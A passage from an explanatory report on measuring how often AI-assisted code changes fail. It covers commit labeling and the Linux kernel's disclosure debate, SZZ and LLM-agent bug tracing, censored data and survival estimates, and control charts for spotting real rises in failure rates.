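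Khosravani and Mockus attribute much of the gap to how projects merge pull requests. Many projects "squash" a pull request, combining its commits into a single new one. Five commits that an agent made under its own name then become one commit in the shared history, often under a person's name, and the agent's label is lost unless someone copies it over. The commit search identified 37 of the 84,704 repositories in which Codex had opened pull requests.

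The choice of trace also affects what kind of work a researcher sees. The agent Devin both opens pull requests and commits directly. Among those that could be sorted by type, its pull requests were 45% new features and 27% fixes, while its commits were 21% new features and 46% fixes. Studies of the same agent could therefore find different failure rates depending on which trace they use. This is also a reason to be cautious about the defect comparisons Khosravani and Mockus make with their own data.

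### What missing labels do to a comparison

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development*, compare 9,428 pull requests by agents with human ones from the same 489 repositories. They count a pull request as human if its author isn't a bot and it has none of the agents' known traces. Public data probably doesn't allow a better method, but any AI-assisted work without a trace ends up in the human group.

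Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes, half of them AI-assisted. Of the 500 AI-assisted changes, 30 (6%) fail, and of the 500 human changes, 20 (4%) fail, so the true gap is 2 percentage points. But only 150 (30%) of the AI-assisted changes are labeled as AI-assisted.

If those 150 are typical, 9 of them fail, which is still 6%. The other 850 changes consist of 500 human ones with 20 failures and 350 unlabeled AI-assisted ones with 21. Together they fail at a rate of 41/850, or about 4.8%. The gap the team measures is therefore only about 1.2 points. In general,

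measured gap = true gap × share of unlabeled changes that are really human

Here the measured gap is 2 × 500/850, or about 1.2 points. The problem gets worse as AI use spreads. If 90% of the changes were AI-assisted and still only 30% of those had labels, 100 of the 730 unlabeled changes would have been made without AI, and the measured gap would shrink to less than 0.3 points.

A team can correct for this if it knows how many of its unlabeled changes were made without AI. It could ask programmers about a random sample of the unlabeled changes, preferably within a day or two of each change and with no penalty for admitting to AI use.

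The formula assumes that labels are missing at random, meaning that AI-assisted changes with a label fail as often as those without one. If they don't, the result can be too high or too low. In each row below, the true failure rates are still 6% and 4%, and 150 AI-assisted changes have labels.

| Labeled AI-assisted changes are | Failure rate with label | Failure rate without label | Measured gap |
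|---|---|---|---|
| typical | 6.0% | 4.8% | +1.2 points |
| safer than the unlabeled ones | 4.0% | 5.2% | −1.2 points |
| riskier than the unlabeled ones | 8.0% | 4.5% | +3.5 points |

In the second row, AI appears to make changes more reliable when it actually makes them less reliable. This could happen if careful programmers are more likely to disclose that they used AI. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have argued about disclosure. One pointed out on the project's mailing list that nobody can prove undisclosed AI use, so a rule "penalizes those who disclose so obviously they won't". Another replied that contributors who hide their AI use lose the maintainers' trust. The third row is also plausible, because agents that do a whole task often sign their commits automatically, while someone who accepts a few suggested lines may leave no trace.

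Adding labels after a failure is even worse. Suppose investigators ask about AI only when a change fails, and so discover the 21 unlabeled AI-assisted failures in the first row. The labeled group then has 171 changes and 30 failures, a rate of 17.5%, while all other changes appear to fail at 2.4%. A gap of 2 points becomes a gap of 15. Investigators should still ask, but the team shouldn't use their answers to calculate a failure rate unless it asks the same question about a sample of successful changes.

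### Labeling at the source

The simplest label is a trailer, a line in a standard format at the end of a commit message. Programmers already use trailers to record who approved a change, and Khosravani and Mockus call for a standard trailer for AI. Some tools add a trailer automatically, which is more reliable than a form that people must remember to fill in.

The Linux kernel's experience suggests that agreeing on a trailer is harder than inventing one. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the kernel's rule to a late 2025 meeting of maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. Contributors were to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model version. A proposed addition to the submission guide warned that leaving it out "may impede the acceptance of your work".

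In July 2026, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated a proposal by the developer Christian Brauner to shorten the line to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). Brauner argued that naming models gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. Corbet mentioned that at least one maintainer was already removing the lines before accepting changes. In a related discussion, someone suggested dropping the requirement because the data was "flawed at best". Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected that it was already useful for many changes to his parts of the kernel. Jori Koolstra replied that the dispute began when Koolstra read the rule and followed it.

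In September, the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* called for the shorter line. By early November, the document no longer called for any AI label, though whoever submits a change must still review AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. That makes clear who is responsible for a failure, but it doesn't help anyone count failures. Brauner has a point that the model's name rarely matters to a maintainer judging one change, but it becomes useful when someone compares thousands of changes.

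Other projects record authorship line by line. The git blame command already shows who last changed each line, but as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out, it doesn't distinguish between a person, an AI system and a mixture of both. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft standard for recording which code came from AI, which model wrote it and which conversation led to it. A tool called Git AI attaches such records to commits. It relies on agents to report which lines they wrote and doesn't try to guess from the style of the code, so it works only with agents that support it and may miss code that someone copies from a chat window.

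Line-by-line records also become harder to interpret once people edit the code. Suppose an agent writes 40 lines to calculate delivery dates and wrongly assumes that every customer is in the same time zone. A programmer then tidies up the code, rewriting most of the lines but keeping the assumption. The records now show mostly human code, although the mistake was the agent's. A programmer might also introduce a mistake into one line of an otherwise correct AI-written change. If the fault is a missing check, there is no line to attribute to anyone.

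To calculate a failure rate, a team can usually label each change as a whole, since the denominator is a count of changes. An AI-assisted change keeps its label no matter how much someone edits it afterward. A team can't tell from the label who made a particular mistake, but it can apply this rule in the same way to changes that fail and changes that don't.

### When most code is AI-assisted

As AI use becomes routine, a team learns less from labeling which changes were AI-assisted. If 95% of a team's 1,000 monthly changes are AI-assisted, only 50 are not, and at a 4% failure rate about 2 of those would fail. Chance could easily double that number or reduce it to zero. The 50 are also likely to be unusual changes, such as tiny corrections or work on problems that the agents couldn't solve.

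By then the team is probably deciding which model to use, how much to let it do alone and who should check the result, rather than whether to use AI. It needs labels for these choices. If its failure rate rises from 5% to 6% just after it switches to a new model, a record of the model version lets it compare changes made with the old and new versions. The comparison is better if the team uses both for a few weeks, because then a busy period affects both. The kernel's shorter line would have made this comparison impossible. In another email in the kernel discussion, a developer noted that the coding tool matters too, since people can use the same model with different tools. The same developer warned that some contributors work with unreleased models whose names they can't disclose. A code name would be enough for counting, as long as it stayed the same.

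AI can do anything from completing a line that a programmer has started to carrying out a whole task from a one-sentence request. Konstantin Ryabitsev, replying to Corbet, suggested a label that lists what the model did, for example "design, codegen, tests", and said it was easy to teach agents to add it. The label would distinguish a change in which AI only wrote the tests from one that it designed, but wouldn't show how closely anyone supervised the work.

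The label should record whether a person, another AI system or no one reviewed the change, because the same agent may be safe when a person reads its changes and unsafe when nobody does. But if a team reserves human review for its riskiest changes, those may fail more often than changes nobody reviewed, making human review look harmful even when it helps.

Every extra category also divides the data further. Four model versions, three levels of autonomy and three kinds of review make 36 combinations, so a team with 500 changes a week would average about 14 in each. For most teams, a few broad categories that programmers or tools fill in every time will be more useful than a detailed scheme with gaps.

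## Tracing a failure back to the change that caused it

Labels show which changes AI helped write. To measure how often those changes fail, a team also has to trace each failure to the change that caused it. The standard research method, SZZ, finds that change for a little under 60% of bugs in the Linux kernel, and also flags many unrelated changes. AI agents now do considerably better. But no method can trace a bug that nobody has discovered, and some bugs stay hidden for years, so recent changes look more reliable than they are. Because recent changes are also more often AI-assisted, a simple comparison of failure rates is biased in AI's favor.

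### The SZZ algorithm

Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, introduced the method that now carries their initials. It assumes that a fix alters the same lines that introduced the bug. There are four steps:

1. Find a commit that fixed a bug, for example by searching commit messages for the number of a bug report.
2. List the lines that the fix changed or deleted.
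3. Look up which earlier commit last touched each of those lines. Today the git blame command does this.
4. Discard commits that can't have caused the bug, mainly those made after someone had already reported it.

Suppose the online shop's code for delivery dates contains these three lines:

| Code | Last changed by |
|---|---|
| `today = server_date()` | commit A, March 3 |
| `days = 2` | commit B, January 10 |
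| `show("Arrives " + format(today + days))` | commit C, May 20 |

On May 2, a customer abroad reports a wrong delivery date. On June 1, a programmer fixes the bug by replacing `server_date()` with `customer_date()` in the first line, and also rewords the message in the third line. SZZ traces the two changed lines to commits A and C. It discards C because that commit was made after the bug report, and correctly identifies A as the source of the bug.

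Small differences in the history would have produced a wrong answer or none:

- **The fix only adds lines.** If the bug is that the code ignores public holidays, the programmer inserts a line that checks for them. She hasn't altered any existing line, so there is nothing to look up.
- **Someone has tidied the code.** If a colleague renamed `today` to `order_day` in April, git blame gives the April commit, although the mistake dates from March. Programmers call this kind of tidying refactoring.
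- **A change has several purposes.** If commit C had been made in April, before the bug report, SZZ would have kept it and named two commits, one of them only because the fix also reworded a message.
- **The cause is in another file.** Perhaps `server_date()` used to return the customer's date until someone changed it elsewhere. Commit A was then correct when its author wrote it, but SZZ names it anyway.
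- **The cause is outside the code.** If the delivery company starts taking three days, the programmer changes `days = 2` to `days = 3`, and SZZ names commit B. No commit introduced this bug.

Researchers have developed many variants to deal with these problems. Some skip changes to comments and spacing, some try to recognize refactoring, and one keeps only the most recent candidate.

### How often SZZ is right

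Testing SZZ requires bugs for which the commit that introduced them is already known. Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, collected fixes from many projects, choosing ones where the developer had named that commit in the commit message. The Linux kernel offers far more fixes of this kind, because its developers have routinely added a "Fixes:" line identifying the commit they are correcting since 2013.

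Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, ran six versions of SZZ on 76,046 of these fixes. They measured precision, the share of identified commits that were true origins, and recall, the share of true origins that were identified. The original version had a precision of 0.42 and a recall of 0.58. The variant that keeps only the most recent candidate had a higher precision, 0.59, but a lower recall, 0.45. All six versions had an F1 score of about 0.5, where F1 combines precision and recall and a perfect method scores 1.

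The original version found every origin for 58% of the fixes and only some for another 1%. It failed on 17% because those fixes only added lines, and on 7% because the origin was in a file with no connection to the fix. In one such case, a developer had changed the unit of a constant that several files shared and forgotten to update one of the files. In nearly all the other failures, the origin was further back in the history of the same line, function or file.

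The developers' labels aren't perfect either. When Lyu and colleagues checked 383 of them by hand, 81% clearly pointed to the cause of the bug. Only 2% clearly didn't, and the rest pointed to a partial cause or were too hard for outsiders to judge. Developers probably also use git blame to fill in the "Fixes:" line. If so, some labels share SZZ's mistakes and make SZZ look more accurate than it is.

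These tests also start from a known fix, so they leave out errors in the first step. *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!* (Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles, 2021) reviewed 1,880 issues that an earlier study of the cloud software OpenStack had treated as bugs. Of these, 29.1% weren't bugs but other kinds of issue, such as requests for improvements. Another 11.3% were bugs with an outside cause, such as a change in someone else's software. SZZ may still link either kind of issue to a commit, which then counts as a failure.

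### Tracing with AI agents

A programmer looking for the origin of a bug uses git blame, but she also reads the fix, works out what was wrong and searches the history for the change that introduced the error. AI agents can now do the same.

Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, gave an agent a fix and the history of every file it touched. On 200 Linux fixes, the agent had an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the original SZZ and 0.64 for the best earlier method. It usually picked a short piece of text from the fix and searched for it. For example, one fix removed a call to `fsleep`, a function that isn't allowed in that part of the kernel, so the agent searched for "fsleep" and found the commit that had added the call.

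The model might have seen the answers to older bugs in training, so Risse and Böhme also tested the agent on 100 fixes made after the training data ended. The agent got 87 right, at about 38 cents each. In four of the 13 failures, the origin was in a file that the fix didn't touch, so the agent could not have found it. In three others, the developers' label may have been wrong.

*AGENTSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent search the whole project for the change that introduced a bug. It had an F1 score of 0.75 on 1,500 Linux fixes, against 0.51 for the original SZZ, using a cheaper model at about a cent per fix. It traced one bug in a storage driver to a rewrite of a shared library four years earlier. Overall, though, it found only 43% of origins in other files, and 64% when the fix only added lines. In a sample of 50 errors, the agent had reported high confidence in 40, so a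 team can't remove most of the mistakes by discarding the answers it is unsure about.

In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 79 bug fixes from Java programs and had it look for the change that introduced each bug, with almost no instructions. It scored 0.77, against 0.39 for the original SZZ algorithm, and rarely used git blame. In 22 cases, Claude Code disagreed with the developers' label at least once. Kondo and colleagues reviewed these by hand and concluded that the agent was wrong in 6, the label was wrong in 7, and the answer was ambiguous or incomplete in 9.

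The agent's score rose to 0.94 after some labels were corrected and 12 of these cases were removed. That is probably too high, because the researchers looked for ambiguous cases only where the agent had disagreed with the label. But 0.77 is probably too low, because it counts some correct answers as mistakes.

A single score also doesn't show which bugs a method finds. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) ran conventional SZZ tools on 279 small artificial code histories, each with a known answer. PyDriller, a popular tool, passed 161. A rule that always named the second commit in the history passed 160, but only 97 of those were histories that PyDriller also passed. In the 14 histories where the fix only added code, none of the tools named any commit. Higo and colleagues haven't tested AI agents this way. Such a test would be worth running, because if AI and people tend to make different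 kinds of mistakes, a method can be fairly accurate overall and still be unfair to one group.

### How companies trace incidents

During an outage, engineers care more about restoring service than finding the cause. They usually start by checking what changed most recently. If the checkout stops working at 2:10 and a release went out at 2:00, they roll back to the previous version. If the errors stop, the release is a likely cause. This is good evidence but not proof, because a rollback often restarts the servers too, and a restart alone can clear a fault.

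If rolling back doesn't help, or the fault is older, engineers can search through past versions. They take one version that works and one that doesn't, test the version halfway between them, and repeat with whichever half must contain the change. Git has a command for this, `git bisect`. Ten rounds are enough to search about 1,000 changes. But the engineers need a test that reliably reproduces the failure, which is hard to write for an outage that happens only under heavy traffic.

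After a serious incident, many companies also write a review with a timeline and a list of contributing factors. Reviews can uncover causes that a search for recent changes would miss. Microsoft, for example, traced its Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 to an update from July. But a review that lists five factors may still leave it unclear which change, if any, should count as the one that failed.

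Smaller incidents often get no review, and the simplest way to trace them is to attribute each one to the latest change before it. This rule is biased against whatever kind of change is most common now. Suppose AI-assisted changes fail exactly as often as others, and a company has 100 incidents. The latest change caused 60 of them, and the other 40 came from older faults triggered by something else, such as a surge in traffic. AI assists with 80% of changes today, but it assisted with only 20% when the older faults entered the code. AI-assisted changes therefore caused 48 of the 60 recent failures and 8 of the 40 older ones, or 56 in total, but the rule attributes 80 to them.

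The rule also depends on when changes are released. A change released at 5 p.m. on Friday may remain the latest for 64 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, while one released on a busy Tuesday may be the latest for only 20 minutes. An old fault that surfaces at a random moment is almost 200 times as likely to do so in the first period as in the second. If programmers often let agents finish a task just before the weekend, AI will look worse for that reason alone.

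A bug that first appears after a change may not have come from that change, as *An extensive empirical study of inconsistent labels in multi-version-project defect data sets* (2021) explains. Even a careful search through versions can therefore find a change that didn't introduce the fault. In four of the ambiguous cases that Kondo and colleagues reviewed, an early commit contained a hidden flaw and a later one triggered it by using the code in a new way. Tests passed before the later commit and failed after it, so git bisect would find the later commit.

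If an agent calls an old, human-written function in a way nobody had tried before and the function fails, the flaw is a person's, but the failure wouldn't have happened without the agent's change. A team should count that failure against AI if it is measuring whether AI raises its failure rate, but not if it is measuring who writes faulty code. It is therefore best to record both the change that introduced the fault and the change that triggered it.

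### Bugs that nobody has found yet

Ahluwalia, Di Penta and Falessi studied more than 4,000 bugs in 19 open-source projects for *On the Need of Removing Last Releases of Data* (2020). Developers sometimes discovered a bug only several releases after it had entered the code. Until then, the faulty code counted as clean, most often in recent releases. The researchers were studying software that learns to predict where bugs are, and its predictions improved when they left the newest releases out of the data.

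The same problem affects any comparison between old and new changes. Suppose that 4% of all changes turn out to have a bug within six months and 7% within a year, whoever wrote them. A team has 1,000 human changes, each exactly a year old, and has found bugs in 70. It also has 1,000 AI-assisted changes, of which 400 are a year old and 600 are six months old. It has found bugs in 28 of the older ones and 24 of the newer ones, or 52 in total. The AI-assisted changes appear to fail at a rate of 5.2% and the human ones at 7%, although changes of the same age fail at the same rate in both groups.

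Statisticians call the data on the 600 newer changes censored, because the team stopped observing those changes before all the failures they would cause had appeared. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while most of the patients are still alive.

The simplest remedy is to use a fixed follow-up window, counting only bugs found within six months of each change and including only changes at least six months old. Both groups then have a rate of 4%. But the team learns nothing about its newest changes and misses any bug found later. If AI-written code tends to have subtler bugs that surface later, a short window will make it look more reliable than it is.

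*IRJIT* (2022) describes a similar waiting time for software that predicts risky changes. A change is labeled clean only after the waiting time ends, and the label can still be corrected if a bug turns up later.

A survival curve makes use of more of the data. It shows what share of changes have no known bug at each age, and the team estimates it one period at a time, using every change it was still observing. In the first six months, it found bugs in 40 of the 1,000 AI-assisted changes, so 96% survived. Only the 400 older changes have been through the next six months. Of these, 384 were still clean at the start, and 12 of them turned out to have bugs, so 372/384, or 96.9%, survived the second period. The share that survives the whole year is

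0.96 × 0.969 ≈ 0.93

This gives a failure rate of 7%, the same as for the human changes. The method, called the Kaplan–Meier estimate, also works when every change has a different age.

The estimate assumes that newer changes will behave like older ones. That is a strong assumption for AI, because a different model may have written the newer ones. In the example, everything the team knows about the second six months comes from changes that are a year old. Code that gets rewritten often can also look more reliable than it was, because if the team replaces a faulty function before anyone notices the bug, the change that introduced it never counts as a failure.

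The rate at which people find bugs also changes over time. AI tools have recently uncovered large numbers of old security flaws. A human change from 2023 was already six months old before these tools were widely used, while people can check an AI-assisted change from 2026 with them from the start. At the same age, the newer change will have more known bugs even if it's no worse. Neither a fixed window nor a survival curve corrects for this, so the team should compare changes released in the same months.

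### Errors that blur a comparison and errors that tilt it

Some tracing errors affect AI-assisted and human changes equally, and these mostly make a real difference harder to see. Others affect one group more and can create a difference or hide one. Take again the team with 500 AI-assisted and 500 human changes, where 30 of the first group and 20 of the second have bugs. Suppose it eventually discovers all 50 bugs but makes mistakes in tracing them:

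| Tracing method | AI-assisted changes | Human changes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes no errors | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| finds no origin for 40% of bugs in each group | 18 | 12 | 1.5 |
| traces 40% of bugs in each group to random changes | 28 | 22 | 1.3 |
| finds no origin for 40% of AI's bugs and 15% of human ones | 18 | 17 | 1.1 |
| traces a quarter of human bugs to AI-assisted changes | 35 | 15 | 2.3 |

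In the second row, the team underestimates both rates but still gets the right ratio, though from fewer bugs. In the third, the wrong answers are spread evenly across both groups, which makes the groups look more alike.

The last two rows are more worrying, because SZZ could plausibly cause either. If AI's typical mistake is to leave out a check, programmers will fix many of its bugs by adding lines, and SZZ will miss them, as in the fourth row. If agents do a lot of refactoring, they will often be the last to change a line that a person got wrong, which leads to the fifth row. Both could happen in the same project, and we have no reason to expect them to cancel out.

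Tracing failures with an AI agent reduces these errors but may add a new one. An agent that reads commit messages can see which changes carry an AI label, which might make it more or less likely to suspect them. The team can prevent this by removing the labels from the copy of the history that the agent searches. This should reduce accuracy only slightly, because Claude Code's score fell only from 0.77 to 0.75 when Kondo and colleagues removed every commit message.

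The team can also measure how much its tracing biases the comparison between AI-assisted and human changes. Programmers who know the code could trace a random sample of bugs by hand, without seeing the AI labels or the tool's answers. The team could then calculate the tool's error rate separately for each group. With 100 bugs per group, the team would probably detect a difference between miss rates of 40% and 15%, but not between 20% and 15%.

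## Control charts: separating a real rise from chance

A team's failure count goes up and down from week to week by chance. A control chart plots the failure rate over time, with limits that chance alone rarely crosses, so that the team investigates only the weeks that stand out. For a team that releases 500 changes a week and normally has a 4% failure rate, the standard chart signals a rise to 6% after about 4 weeks on average, but a rise to 5% only after about 22. Extra rules for what counts as a signal shorten the wait but cause more false alarms. AI makes the charts harder to use, partly because many teams have no record of what was normal before they adopted it.

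### Common causes and special causes

In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931), Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories asked readers to write the letter *a* several times and make every copy the same. Nobody can, because the paper isn't smooth, the pencil lead isn't uniform and many other small things vary. But one person's letters stay within a certain range and still look different from someone else's. Shewhart called a process controlled if past experience lets people predict, within limits, how it will vary.

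By this definition, a team whose failure rate has stayed near 4% for a year has a controlled process, though not necessarily a good one. The statistician W. Edwards Deming, in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (1971), distinguished the common causes of this everyday variation from special causes. A new coding agent that mishandles dates would be a special cause. Mohammed, in *Statistical Process Control*, stresses that the two kinds of cause need different remedies. A team can find and remove a special cause, but to reduce common-cause variation it has to change the process itself.

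One mistake is to react to noise. Suppose the team has 27 failures in a week instead of its usual 20, and a manager bans the coding agent. Chance alone produces 27 or more in about one week in 14, and the next week is nearly always better, so the ban will seem to have worked. The opposite mistake is to ignore a real shift. Wider control limits make the team less likely to react to noise but more likely to miss a real shift.

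Some evidence suggests that the charts help in practice. *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions* cites research in which control limits kept hospital decision-makers from overreacting to normal variation. It also cites a randomized trial that linked the charts to fewer bad outcomes after surgery.

### Charting the share of changes that fail

The usual chart for a failure rate is the p-chart, where *p* stands for proportion. The team first chooses a baseline, a period when the process was stable. Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed (2026), in *The I′-chart*, warn that limits become less reliable with fewer than about 20 to 25 points. Suppose the team uses 25 weeks, in which it released 12,500 changes and 500 of them failed. The average rate is *p* = 500/12,500, or 4%, and with *n* changes a week the limits are

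*p* ± 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For 500 changes a week, the square root is about 0.88 percentage points, so the limits are about 1.4% and 6.6%. The chart signals a rise when a week has 34 or more failures.

The team then checks whether any baseline week falls outside the limits. If one does because of something that won't happen again, such as a botched database migration, the team should leave that week out and recalculate the limits. It then plots each new week as the results come in. If the team counts every failure found within 30 days of a change, each point will arrive a month late.

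The average run length is the average number of points before a signal. Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen (2018), in *Sense and sensibility*, give the formula, which is 1 divided by the probability that any one point signals. For the p-chart, this probability comes from adding up the exact binomial probabilities of 34, 35, 36 and so on up to 500 failures:

| True failure rate | Chance of 34 or more failures in a week | Average wait for a signal |
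|---|---|---|
| 4% (no change) | 0.22% | 457 weeks |
| 5% | 4.5% | 22 weeks |
| 6% | 25% | 4 weeks |

The false alarms are therefore almost nine years apart. But a rise to 5% will cause about 110 extra failures before the chart signals it, and in one case out of ten the signal will take about 50 weeks or longer.

Small errors in the baseline also matter. Even with 25 weeks of data, a team can estimate the true rate only to within about 0.35 percentage points. If the true rate was 4% but the team measured 4.35%, the chart would signal only at 36 failures, and the average time to detect a rise to 5% would increase from 22 weeks to 51.

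### Rules for several weeks together

A single point outside the limits is a good sign of a large shift. According to *Looking for Signals on SPC charts*, checking for such points works best for shifts of at least 1.5 to 2 standard deviations. For the team above, a rise to 5% is a shift of only about 1.1 standard deviations.

Run rules look for patterns across several points. The best-known set comes from a 1956 handbook by Western Electric, a maker of telephone equipment. It treats any of these as a signal:

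1. one point more than three standard deviations from the average
2. two out of three points in a row more than two standard deviations away, on the same side
3. four out of five points in a row more than one standard deviation away, on the same side
4. eight points in a row on the same side of the average.

The next table shows what the team gains and loses by adding the fourth rule, or by lowering the upper limit instead. It includes only signals of a rise.

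| The chart signals after | Average time between false alarms | Average wait, rise to 5% | Average wait, rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| a week with 34 or more failures | 457 weeks | 22 weeks | 4.0 weeks |
| the same, or eight weeks in a row with more than 20 | 338 weeks | 13 weeks | 3.7 weeks |
| a week with 29 or more failures | 32 weeks | 4 weeks | 1.7 weeks |

The eight-week rule is worth using here because it cuts the time taken to detect a rise to 5% by about 40% and adds few false alarms. The closer limit detects the rise much faster, but the team would investigate a false alarm every seven or eight months. Cumulative charts, which add up small deviations over many weeks, detect a small, lasting rise faster with the same number of false alarms.

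Using all the rules at once produces more false alarms. *Western Electric rules* gives an average of one every 92 points with all four rules, compared with one every 370 with the first rule alone. Both figures include signals in both directions and assume normally distributed data.

In *Run Charts Revisited*, Anhøj and Olesen (2014) used simulations to test the common rule that treats a series of steadily rising points as a trend, and found it "virtually useless" for detecting gradual change. Anhøj prefers to look for unusually long runs on one side of the median, or for a line that crosses the median unusually rarely. With 24 points, a run of more than eight points, or fewer than eight crossings, would count as a signal. A team should choose its rules before looking at the data, because almost any series contains some pattern that looks odd afterward.

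### Failures per request, and failures that are rare

The p-chart assumes that each change either fails or doesn't, but sometimes one opportunity can produce several failures. *The problem with dichotomizing quality improvement measures* gives the example of a patient whose muscles are still partly paralyzed after surgery. Staff may have failed to monitor the paralysis and also given the wrong dose of the drug that reverses it. In other cases, it is more natural to count failures per unit of use or time. *From Software Factory to Solution Factory* (2026), for example, models an AI coding system's failures as a rate per project per week.

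A u-chart is the right choice for such data. If *u* is the average number of failures per unit and *n* is the number of units in a given week, the limits are

*u* ± 3√(*u*/*n*)

Suppose an online service averages 2 failures per million requests. In a week with 8 million requests, the upper limit is 2 + 3√(2/8), or 3.5 per million. In a holiday week with 2 million requests, the limit is 5 per million, because the failure rate varies more by chance when there are fewer requests.

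Neither chart works well for rare events. If 1 change in 1,000 causes a severe outage, the team will have none in about 60% of weeks. The p-chart's upper limit then lies between two and three outages, and chance alone will produce three or more about once every 70 weeks.

The g-chart turns the measurement around and plots the number of opportunities between one failure and the next. If the average gap is *g*, the limits are

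*g* ± 3√(*g*(*g* + 1))

*SPC Charts for Rare Events* applies it to 2,193 births, including 16 in which the baby had signs of a lack of oxygen. A run of at least 518 births without a case would signal an improvement. But the formula gives a lower limit below zero, so no gap between cases, however short, can signal a rise.

The team could instead look for eight gaps in a row below the median. If outages doubled to 1 in 500 changes, this rule would take 36 outages on average to detect the rise, or about 36 weeks. The imperfect p-chart would take about 12 weeks. *SPC Charts for Rare Events* therefore recommends using the p-chart mainly to detect deterioration and the g-chart to detect improvement.

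### Baselines that already include AI

A chart shows only whether a process has changed since the baseline. Suppose AI-assisted changes fail 6% of the time and human ones 4%, and half of the team's changes were already AI-assisted when it started its chart. The baseline is then 5%, and the chart will look stable because AI's extra failures are part of the common-cause variation. If the team later uses AI for every change and its failure rate rises to 6%, the chart will take 24 weeks to signal, instead of the 4 it would have taken with a baseline from before AI.

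Software teams can often reconstruct an earlier baseline, since the code history contains old changes and reverts. But they have to count old and new failures using the same follow-up window and tracing method.

Updating the baseline can also hide a rise. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2023) includes regular maintenance of the limits as a separate phase of monitoring, which makes sense when a process has changed for a known reason. But if a team automatically recalculates its limits from the previous 25 weeks while its failure rate climbs steadily from 4% to 6% over a year, each new week's rate will be only about half a percentage point above its baseline, so the chart may never signal. It is safer to keep the original baseline on the chart and record the reason for every update.

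### Growing volumes and clustered failures

AI often increases the number of changes, so the control limits have to be recalculated. At 2,000 changes a week, the upper limit for a 4% baseline falls from 6.6% to 5.3%, and the average time to detect a rise to 5% falls from 22 weeks to about 4. A team that kept the old limit would almost never get a signal of that rise.

A fall in volume can make chance variation look like a real rise. Anhøj and colleagues charted the average blood sugar of children at a Danish diabetes clinic, and April 2020 was above the upper limit. That was the first month of Covid lockdown, when the clinic saw far fewer patients than usual. Once they allowed for the smaller number of patients, April was within the limits.

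Another problem is that p-charts give false alarms when volumes are very large. The formula assumes that every change has the same chance of failing and that failures are independent, but some weeks are harder than others, and failures cluster. Ordinary chance hides much of this extra variation in a small team, but a large company's limits are so tight that harmless variation crosses them.

*Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* uses 20 weeks of data from English emergency departments, which had about 280,000 visits a week. On average, staff saw 95.3% of patients within four hours. The ordinary formula puts the control limits only 0.12 percentage points from this average, so 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them, and a manager who took the chart literally would investigate each one.

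The usual correction comes from the statistician David Laney. Laney, in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, measures the extra variation instead of assuming there is none:

1. For each week, divide the distance from the average by that week's standard deviation according to the ordinary formula.
2. Take the difference between each result and the next, ignoring the sign.
3. Average these differences and divide by 1.128, a constant that turns an average difference into a standard deviation.
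4. Multiply the width of the limits by the answer.

If failures are independent, the answer is about 1 and the limits don't change. For the emergency departments it is about 10.6, which moves the limits to 1.3 points from the average, so all 20 weeks fall within them.

The correction can also change conclusions about individual hospitals. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* compares 41 institutions that treat heart patients. Several were outliers before a similar correction, but afterward only one stood out as worse than expected.

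But wider limits make real changes harder to see. If the team with 500 changes a week had a factor of 1.5, its average time to detect a rise to 5% would roughly double. The correction also treats all the week-to-week variation in the baseline as normal. If a coding agent sometimes makes the same mistake in dozens of changes at once, and the baseline includes such weeks, the formula will widen the limits to accommodate them. A team should therefore investigate why a factor is large before accepting it.

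### What to do after a signal

A signal means something has probably changed, but not necessarily that AI is responsible. *Assured autonomy* (2025), which proposes control charts as a template for monitoring autonomous AI systems, recommends setting explicit rules in advance for how to respond to a signal.

*Using SPC in Healthcare* describes an order of investigation that starts with the likeliest explanations and ends with the least likely. For a software team, it might look like this:

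| Check | Questions to ask |
|---|---|
| Data | Did the team change what it counts as a failure, or how it reports and traces them? Did the number of changes fall? |
| Case mix | Is the team doing harder or riskier work than in the baseline period? |
| Resources | Has it lost experienced staff or time for testing? |
| Tools and process | Did it switch to a new model, give agents more freedom or review fewer changes? |
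| Individuals | Is one person's work behind the rise? |

A coding agent belongs with the tools, even if the team talks about it like a colleague. Leaving individuals until last also makes fear of blame less likely to discourage reporting.

A case from two English hospitals shows why investigators should check the data first. The hospitals' joint mortality ratio, which compares actual deaths with the number a statistical model predicts, rose from 99 to 118 in a year. Mohammed and Stevens (2013), in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, plotted actual and predicted deaths separately and found that actual deaths were stable but predicted deaths had fallen. At the hospital with the larger jump, staff had started recording fewer of each patient's other illnesses, so the model underestimated the patients' risk of dying. Mohammed and Stevens could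 not say how much of the increase this explained, but the hospitals' own review of patient records found no significant concerns about care.

Case mix may matter less when tracking one team over time than when comparing teams. *Case-mix and the use of control charts in monitoring mortality rates* found that, for deaths after heart surgery in New York, charts with and without risk adjustment agreed well over time but only moderately when comparing hospitals. This finding is less reassuring for software, because a team can give agents a new kind of work within weeks.

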